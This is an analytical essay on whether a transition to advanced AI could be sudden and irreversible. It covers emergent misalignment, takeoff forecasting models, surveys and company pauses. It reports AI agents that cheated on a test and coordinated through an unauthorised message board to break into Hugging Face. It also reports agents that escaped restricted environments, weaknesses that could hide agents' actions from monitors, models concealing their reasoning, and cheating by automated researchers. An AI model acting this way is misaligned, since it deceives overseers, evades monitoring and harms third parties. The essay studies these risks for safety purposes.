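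Two of OpenAI's results suggest that broad misalignment may be less common outside the laboratory. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. Fine-tuning on bad answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuning left it slightly incoherent.

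### Training bad behaviour away

Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, but training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely, even when the examples weren't about ethics or safety. Reversing the change therefore took less training than causing it.

However, another set of bad examples could presumably bring the behaviour back in the restored model. The original GPT-4o also contained the toxic feature, so further training suppresses the behaviour without removing the potential for it.

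*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tested whether AI could make such repairs by itself. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and power-seeking, but not emergent misalignment. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model for up to 48 hours. They could see one another's results. A separate program checked each method on test questions the agents never saw.

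The best methods reduced all ten kinds of behaviour, including on a test that the agents had not optimised for, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because their figure is the best of about 150 attempts, while the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results.

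A smaller trial came closer to what a company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on a version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it raised that version's score on a broad audit of its behaviour to 65 per cent. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72 per cent.

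These results count against the fifth premise, but only for behaviour that somebody can measure. The agents improved their methods by trying to raise a score, and methods tuned to a single test did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues list unknown or rare failures first among the ways this approach could go wrong, because without a test the agents have nothing to improve. They did not check whether the repairs last through extensive further reinforcement learning. The agents tried to cheat in 2.4 per cent of their attempts, mostly by rerunning the same model to get a higher score by chance. A monitoring program caught these cases, and none of them was the winning method, but more determined cheating might be harder to catch.

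The third and fifth premises are therefore connected. Developers have no test for behaviour that nobody predicted, and they can start to train it away only after someone notices it.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains their findings, and Greenblatt, one of the three, published a summary under the same title (2026).

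Each agent was supposed to work alone, but between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, mainly to help one another cheat on the test. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined.

The agents joined for oddly narrow reasons. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They had already found a way to get the answers by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if it detected this, and they hoped to learn how to make the cheating look legitimate. Others wanted the solutions to particular tasks, or access to computers and accounts that the group could share. Greenblatt reports that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people.

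This behaviour was collective. Agents built on each other's discoveries, one with a larger budget than most organised much of the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. A test of any single agent could not have shown this. Another study suggests that the problem is more general. According to Anthropic's summary of its paper *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, teams of agents find better solutions than single agents but behave worse.

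The outbreak took hours, but the habit behind it was about two months old. One agent posted the first message on 8 July, and more than 50 had posted within a few hours. This growth resembles a supercritical feedback loop, since every message gave other agents a reason to take part. OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, so someone who had looked at their communications then could have had a warning.

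The investigation doesn't show where the habit came from, because it covered little more than one week and the agreement with OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether misbehaviour emerged suddenly and whether particular training runs had rewarded it. One clue is that most of the activity came from an unreleased model that the investigators call highly persistent, and only about 5 per cent from GPT-5.6 Sol. But people outside OpenAI don't know how many agents ran on each model, so they can't tell whether those on the unreleased model were more likely to join in.

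### Which premises hold

Emergent behaviour occurs, at least in the ordinary sense that models do things nobody designed, and it can change the pace of AI progress. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed step-by-step reasoning as helping only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. After more than two years of deliberate work, it became the basis of the reasoning models that Epoch AI credits with faster progress. The Hugging Face incident slowed progress, since OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards.

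The premise that emergent behaviour arrives suddenly is much weaker. Some individual skills do appear abruptly within a training run, even when measured with continuous metrics, and agents can spread a behaviour among themselves within hours. But no broad measure of ability has jumped in this way so far. People can forecast much of what they already measure, though nobody publicly predicted emergent misalignment. The premise that nobody can remove such behaviour is false in the cases researchers have tested, but they have not yet tested behaviour that a model hides or that exists only among many agents.

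No known case satisfies all five premises. The ability to do arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly but threatened nobody. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers, but it built up gradually, and training on 200 examples reversed it. The Hugging Face attack comes closest because it was unexpected, spread fast and had serious consequences. It also shows why removing a behaviour may not undo a change. Further training could alter what the agents do next time, but it could not take back the data they had already obtained.

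## What could make a transition hard to reverse

As with the Hugging Face attack, people could probably undo some consequences of a larger change in AI but not others. It therefore matters what they would be trying to reverse, which could be the spread of knowledge about how to build AI, the availability of a particular model, the pace of development, or a loss of human control.

### Knowledge of a method

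Nobody can take back a method once enough people know it. Knowledge is easy to copy, and the person who passes it on still has it. Secrecy usually only delays the spread, because rivals who learn that something works know where to look. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its training in detail. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar results and published the main steps of its training.

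Institutions sometimes lose knowledge that only a few people hold. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more, it had few records of the process and most of the experts had left, and relearning the process took years. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on unwritten skill, so the world could partly uninvent them if designers stopped work and trained no successors.

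AI methods are harder to lose in this way, because much of what researchers know ends up in code that other people can run without fully understanding it. A few companies hold most of the unwritten knowledge, such as how to keep a training run stable across tens of thousands of chips, and it would fade if they all stopped. But an AI good enough to do research might rediscover it. Knowledge is therefore the most nearly permanent of the four. It is also the least dangerous on its own, because using it still requires chips, electricity and time.

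### Copies of a model

A finished model is a file of numbers, known as its weights. If only the developer has the file, customers must send their requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can cut off their access. Claude Fable 5 went out of use in this way when it was suspended in 2026.

A developer can also make a release easier to reverse by starting with a small group of users. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Cyber, which it says can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems without human help. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, selected organisations that do authorised security work got access first, and the rest of the programme's customers were to follow within weeks. In OpenAI's tests, the model overstepped its limits less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for its predecessor.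 If the first users find a higher rate in practice, OpenAI will have few customers to disconnect.

Once developers publish the weights of an open-weight model, nobody can recall them. Governments could make such a model harder to use, since the largest ones need servers with several expensive chips and hosting companies can refuse to run them, but governments could not find and delete every private copy.

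Recent estimates put the best open-weight models roughly four months behind the best closed ones. This limits what a company can achieve by withdrawing a model, because after about four months anyone with enough hardware may be able to run something similar. But the estimate compares only released models, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic outperform every released system in mathematics, science and AI research. If a company keeps a model private for six months and open developers match it four months after its release, the company has the ability ten months before open developers do. Keeping the model private might lengthen the lag further, because other developers can train their own models on its answers only once it is released.

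A closed model could also end up outside its developer's control if someone stole it or if it copied itself to other computers. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models are getting better at the separate steps of such copying, but it cautions that success in simplified tests doesn't show that they could do it under real-world conditions.

### The pace of development

Stopping development is technically simple, because a training run ends when its operators stop the chips. OpenAI did this twice in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety policy. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

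OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

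Outsiders cannot easily judge whether 11 days were enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

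OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it wanted more time to meet its safety criteria. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers waited only weeks for a newer version, so shelving one model did little to slow the release of new models, though the extra time may have made the later model safer.

Anthropic's interruptions were similarly limited. In the summer, it paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks, for several weeks. Exame reports that Anthropic has also delayed a stage of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, to strengthen security.

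Competition is the main obstacle to a longer pause. A company that pauses alone falls behind, and its pause does the world little good if its rivals continue. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic has still paused some work since then.

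Some of the people building these systems now want more than short pauses. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources for the view that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some employees are confident the problems can be fixed, while others want to end training of new models. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. Neither company has announced a general halt.

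The pace of development is therefore reversible in the short run, at a cost one company can bear. A lasting slowdown would need agreement among companies and probably among states, and a way for each to check that the others were complying.

### Human control

Losing control would be worse than the other changes because people would also lose the means to reverse them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the extreme case permanent human disempowerment. Even if people survived and lived comfortably, they would no longer have meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation or any realistic way to regain it.

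People who hand decisions to AI may still be able to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that they may still have the right to overrule the AI, something to replace it with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone arguing that control would be lost for good has to explain why all of these would fail. Anyone arguing that a sudden disaster would be irreversible likewise has to explain what would prevent recovery, since recovery can follow even a global catastrophe.

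The simplest way to regain control is to switch the AI off. This works only if somebody notices the problem and can reach every running copy. It also requires that people are willing to go without whatever the AI was doing, and that nobody powerful enough to keep it running opposes the shutdown.

Dangerous behaviour may become harder to notice. Business Today reports that some advanced systems conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations, which weakens one of the main ways researchers look for such behaviour. OpenAI's tests in September were more encouraging. The company said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a fairly low standard, though, because it doesn't rule out routes that a capable agent could exploit with some effort.

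Switching off every copy of a model is easy while it runs only on its developer's computers, but close to impossible once its weights are public. How disruptive it would be to go without AI depends on how far people have kept the skills to manage without it. A government or company that owes its power to AI might also refuse to switch it off, even if everyone else wanted it off and the AI itself obeyed every instruction.

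Together these obstacles could be impossible to overcome, but the evidence for them is much thinner than the evidence on competition. In 2026 OpenAI stopped its agents each time it decided to. The widening gap that Mills's sources describe is a warning, but as Sienicki and Sienicki explain, it does not prove that control is failing. A gap can widen safely for a while if safeguards began with a large margin, and a gap that stays the same may already be too wide. Nobody can say how much margin is left, because there is no common scale for measuring AI's power and people's ability to restrain it.

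### Would the window for action close?

Competition and loss of control both appear in the most prominent recent warning about irreversibility, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026. Its main warning is that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Alan Chan is the first of more than 20 authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern neural networks, as well as Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

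Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Once AI reaches expert level at this research, the argument goes, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. If the feedback between better AI and faster research is strong enough, years of progress could take months or less. People might by then have little or no oversight of the research. Superintelligent systems could irreversibly escape human control, or whoever was slightly ahead could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

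Chan and colleagues are more confident in some of these steps than in others. They describe the evidence for strong feedback as preliminary. They also call their extrapolations tentative, including the one that has AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Olson's *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself* (2026) lists developments that they think could prevent many of their scenarios, including shortages of compute, difficulties with automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs. They accept that the effects outside AI research are uncertain, and Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) gives their example of technological advances that would have to wait for new supply chains.

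IFP, an American think tank, independently reached a similar view of where the evidence is strongest. It examined a letter in which employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but said it is less well understood how much this would accelerate AI or what risks it would bring. It still thought some preparation was worthwhile.

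People would lose the chance to reverse even a very fast acceleration only if they responded too slowly. The amount of progress AI makes before anyone stops it is the pace of progress multiplied by the time people take to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards for about two months when they attacked Hugging Face. If a similar problem went unnoticed for two months while research ran ten times as fast as it does today, AI would advance as much in that time as it would in 20 months at today's pace.

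OpenAI responded much faster in September. If we count back from 1 October, its pause began on 20 September, the same day an agent got past the company's network filter, according to the Press Trust of India. If AI progressed at ten times the present pace, a one-day delay would allow only ten days' worth of progress at today's rate. So a company with good monitoring might keep up with a very fast acceleration. Governments would find it much harder, because a law that took two years to pass would come after 20 years' worth of progress.

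The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, since none had begun. They show that a company can stop expensive research at short notice, which counts against the view that commercial pressure already makes any pause impossible. But a company would give up more progress by pausing during an explosion. If research ran ten times as fast as it does now, an 11-day pause would lose as much progress as the company now makes in 110 days.

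The value of a lead could also grow. In the simple model of the research loop described earlier, AI starts by growing at 50 per cent a year, and the exponent r determines whether growth then slows or speeds up. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one a year ahead of the other.

| Exponent r | Leader's advantage when it is 1 year along the path | Leader's advantage when it is 9 years along the path |
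|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 1.65 times | 1.65 times |
| 1.2 | 1.7 times | 32 times |

The lead stays at one year, but it becomes far more valuable if the loop is supercritical (r above 1). An intelligence explosion could thus turn a modest lead into a decisive one, as Chan and colleagues fear. Both companies also have a reason not to pause, since the leader could lose an enormous advantage and the follower would face a rival pulling away. States have the same reason not to pause, and Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. If r is below 1, the advantage shrinks with time and there is less to lose by pausing.

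Their proposals are mostly ways to prepare for a stop in case one is needed. They include placing auditors inside the leading companies, limiting how fast capabilities may grow, and having the means to shut down risky experiments. They also include developing tools in advance to verify an international agreement, so that countries could slow down without fear of falling behind. These preparations make sense even if an intelligence explosion is fairly unlikely, because an agreement that takes years to negotiate won't help if negotiations begin with only months left.

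### Slow adoption and fast research

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will have much more time than this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and people and organisations adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about four decades to gain much from electric power because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. If AI spreads in the same way, its effects will arrive gradually, and people can correct mistakes as they go.

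CSET describes a related view of AI research, in which AI tools make people more productive, as modern programming languages and spreadsheets do, but people still direct the work.

The main reply is that a software loop inside one company doesn't depend on others adopting AI. The company that builds a model is its first user, and can use it in its own research without customers or outside approval. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads grew sharply within months, whereas factories took decades to adopt electricity.

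This is a good answer on the pace of research, but it doesn't show that the rest of the world would change equally fast. A laboratory of brilliant AI researchers would not by itself rebuild hospitals or power stations. To do sudden and irreversible harm, AI would need a way to affect people who had not adopted it. Cyberattacks are one such way, since Hugging Face never chose to use the agents that broke into it. A government that feared a rival might also deploy AI in its armed forces before testing it properly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where AI can do harm only after many organisations have decided to rely on it.

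A technology that is adopted slowly can also become hard to give up. Slow adoption gives people time to notice mistakes, but each year adds to what they would lose by stopping. Electricity spread over decades, which left plenty of time to correct its faults, but no modern country could now give it up without enormous loss of life.

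## What takeoff forecasts assume and how early a transition could be seen

The faster takeoff is, the less time people would have to respond, and several researchers have built computer models to estimate its speed. In most of these models, the builders choose a starting point and an end point, estimate how much AI has to improve in between, and simulate how quickly research produces that improvement as AI takes over more of the work. Much of the input is guesswork, and fairly small changes to it can shorten the simulated transition from decades to months.

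### Distance divided by speed

The best-known early model, now mostly of historical interest, is from *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023). Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. Takeoff in the usual sense starts roughly when this period ends.

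Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do all the tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as training it to do a fifth of them, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed possible. The evidence was thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which implies a factor of about 100,000. A bold extrapolation from brain size and IQ scores gave a factor of only about 100.

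A simplified version of the model, in which AI does not help with research, shows how much this guess matters. Companies gain one factor of ten by using a larger share of the world's chips for their biggest training run. Higher spending on chips, better chips and better algorithms together add 0.4 factors of ten a year. A distance of 10,000, or four factors of ten, takes (4 − 1)/0.4 = 7.5 years to cover. If the distance is 100, or two factors of ten, it takes (2 − 1)/0.4 = 2.5 years.

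In the full model, AI's help with research shortens the transition by a factor of about 2.5. Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs and got a median of 2.9 years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. Some inputs came from data, such as the finding that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research had led to roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. Davidson had to guess others, including the distance, when investors would "wake up" to AI's potential, and how much the tasks AI couldn't do would hold back the rest.

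At least one of Davidson's guesses was too cautious. Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every two and a half years, but Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that it triples every year, about four times as fast. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's settings put AI that can do practically all cognitive work in 2040, and newer data on compute and algorithms bring this forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The newer data correct the date but don't test the forecast of how long the transition would take.

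### After AI takes over the research

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden modelled the next stage, in which AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. The result depends on three inputs: how much research speeds up when AI takes over, whether better software makes up for ideas getting harder to find (the ratio λ/β), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten.

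Past data give some guidance on the ratio, but the other two inputs rest mostly on judgement. To estimate the limits of software, one author asked various people how it might become more efficient than the human brain and by how much, then had reviewers check the answers. In an online discussion, the same author agreed that the uncertainty was far wider than the range used in the simulations. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

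The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, models the whole path from automated coding to superintelligence. The group extrapolates METR's time horizons to an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire programming staff. AI next acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the company's best researcher. It then does all the research and may go on to become superintelligent, which the group defines as being twice as far ahead of the best people as they are ahead of the median professional, in virtually all cognitive tasks.

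Better programming helps less and less as the company runs short of chips for experiments. The speed of takeoff then depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, and superintelligence can follow within months. Otherwise, the acceleration may stop until the company gets more chips.

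With Lifland's settings, the model gives superintelligence a 26 per cent chance of arriving within a year of the automated coder and a 43 per cent chance of arriving within three. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30 and 60 per cent, partly because the model leaves out AI's work on designing and making chips. METR's trend is measured, but the time horizon that an automated coder would need is a guess, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that many other inputs are guesses too. In an April 2026 update, the group put the recent doubling time of METR's horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. The doubling time mostly affects the forecast date of the automated coder, and is much less informative about research taste. Kokotajlo considers this the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but trusts it less on the speed of takeoff than on dates.

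All these models estimate how abrupt a transition would be. None of them estimates whether people could reverse it.

### Similar dates, very different speeds

Burtsev's simulations show most clearly how one assumption can turn a sudden takeoff into a gradual one. The table shows four runs that differ only in how strongly better AI speeds up research. The earlier discussion of the research loop covered the extreme cases, but the middle rows are just as informative.

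| Feedback strength | Years until human-level AI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Doubling the strength from 3 to 6 brings human-level AI forward by four and a half years and cuts the takeoff from about twelve years to less than three. From the top row to the bottom, the wait for human-level AI shrinks by a factor of about five, but the takeoff shrinks by a factor of more than 100, because feedback has more time to build up before the later milestone. Two people could therefore roughly agree on when human-level AI will arrive and still disagree widely about how long the takeoff will last.

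### What surveys ask

Most surveys cover only the date, but AI Impacts also asked about the pace of progress in its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some of them were asked to judge the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within less than five years. A little over half thought there was at least an even chance that this was broadly correct, and about three in ten thought it likely or very likely. This shows that many AI researchers take the idea seriously, but it isn't a forecast of takeoff speed, because the question was about technology in general, in a scenario where AI had already taken over research.

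Answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the same survey, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116. The median date for tasks had been 2060 in the survey a year before.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In one round, 205 of them gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, with the middle half of the probability between 2039 and 2065. In an earlier round, which covered speed more directly, the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance that by 2030 the world would most resemble a "rapid" scenario, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. However, that question combines speed with date, so someone who expects an abrupt takeoff in 2040 would give the scenario a low probability.

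In a small METR study in August 2025, experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. This is a better question because it specifies a rate, the size of the change and a deadline, so people will be able to check the answers.

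Nobody can yet check forecasts of takeoff speed against outcomes, but forecasts of AI's abilities have tended to be too slow. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and AI experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to distrust slow forecasts in general, but it doesn't prove that progress will accelerate, because people can also underestimate steady progress if they fail to extrapolate the trend.

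### Models that fit the same past

Critics of takeoff models object that the choice of equation can decide the answer before any data go in. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two possible formulas for capability, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = A × T, or capability = min(A, T) × T

In the second formula, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If A is 5 and T is 10, both formulas give 50. Suppose compute stays at 10 while AI researchers raise A to 1,000. The first formula then gives a capability of 10,000 and the second gives 100. The formulas give the same results whenever A is below T, so someone who had observed AI only during that period could not tell whether to expect an explosion in capability or a stall.

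The second formula is deliberately extreme. Cunningham and colleagues also avoid part of the problem by estimating only how strongly the research loop responds to a small improvement, which doesn't require the full equation. This is a good way to judge whether acceleration is self-sustaining now, but forecasting takeoff also requires predicting how that response will change as AI improves, which does require an equation. The AI Futures Project's revisions show how much the choice of equation matters. Its earlier model predicted full automation of programming in 2027 or 2028, and the new one predicts it in 2032. Most of the change came from modelling the automation of research differently, not from new evidence.

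Even with the right equation, past data may not be enough to estimate the numbers that matter. In Jones's equation, data from a period of steady progress can be used to estimate only the ratio λ/β. If λ and β were both 0.4 or both 0.8, the ratio would be 1, and steady growth in the number of researchers would have produced identical progress. But if AI suddenly increased research labour tenfold, progress would at first become 2.5 times as fast with the lower values and 6.3 times as fast with the higher ones. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the returns to research assumes steady growth, and they plan to work on measuring those returns under other conditions.

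Modellers usually respond by running thousands of simulations with different inputs. This is better than a single guess, but somebody still has to choose the range of inputs, as the discussion of software's limits showed. The randomised experiments inside AI companies described earlier would help more.

Trend extrapolation has a different weakness, since a trend can change. METR's time horizons would grow about 13-fold in two years at their average pace since 2019, but almost 300-fold at their faster pace since 2024. The AI Futures Project replies that extrapolation has probably still done better than intuition alone. Its model lets the trend speed up as AI accelerates research, or slow down if compute runs short, but the size of each change again depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

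### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

If forecasts are this uncertain, people might hope to recognise the change when it begins. Burtsev's analysis suggests that the pace of progress would be a poor warning. The research loop becomes self-amplifying when the reproduction number R passes 1, but close to that point the amplification is very weak. The growth rate of a small extra gain in capability is approximately

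v × σ × (R − 1) / (1 + v × σ × R × τ)

where v is the current pace of progress, σ is how quickly progress gets harder, and τ is the delay before an improvement helps with further research. At R = 1 the growth rate is zero, and it changes smoothly on either side.

Suppose v × σ is 1 per year, so that a year of progress makes further progress about 2.7 times as hard, and suppose the delay is six months. If R is 0.9, an extra gain shrinks by about 7 per cent a year. If R is 1.1, it grows by about 7 per cent a year and takes more than a decade to double. The difference would be hard to see in benchmark scores, especially if the company were also buying more chips.

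A supercritical period could pass unnoticed. In the run with a feedback strength of 3, R peaks at about 1.06 and falls below 1 well before AI reaches human level. The run shows no obvious takeoff, but human-level AI arrives 11 years earlier than it would without feedback.

The danger is that R may keep rising. Growth would then become easy to see, but only after the loop had been amplifying itself for a while. A laboratory that wants earlier warning has to measure the loop's parts.

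### What laboratories could measure

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could collect and share. The most useful items include:

| Quantity | What is public now | What companies could add |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to run AI for research | almost nothing | spending by research area over time |
| Research staff | mostly total headcounts | numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers separated |
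| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year | training compute for models since 2024 |
| Effect of better AI on productivity | mainly staff surveys | randomised trials of the benefit from extra capability |
| What AI can discover alone | mostly benchmark results | results on real training problems, and how they improve with spending |

Burtsev would add measures of how much of each improvement survives into the next model, how long a development cycle takes, how quickly research gets harder, and how much laboratories gain from one another's advances, since laboratories may be supercritical only as a group. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, also proposes tracking how widely researchers use AI and how they spend their time. Those records are easier to collect and show how much work AI does, but they don't show whether each improvement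 makes the next one easier.

Repeated trials could warn a company that it was approaching Cunningham and colleagues' 15 per cent threshold while its overall progress still looked normal. For example, trials on successive models might show that each extra ECI point raised research productivity by 6, then 9, then 12 per cent. But if each result could be wrong by five percentage points either way, the company couldn't tell whether the third model had already crossed the threshold. The 15 per cent figure is also uncertain, so a cautious company would have to act well before its measurements reached it.

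Forethought expects AI to take over software research more suddenly than chip design or manufacturing, because the tasks are less varied, need no physical work and provide far more training data. A large jump in software ability could then shorten delays in the chip industry and start its feedback loops very suddenly. Slow automation in chip-making would therefore be little reassurance that a transition is far off if the software loop was already close to its threshold.
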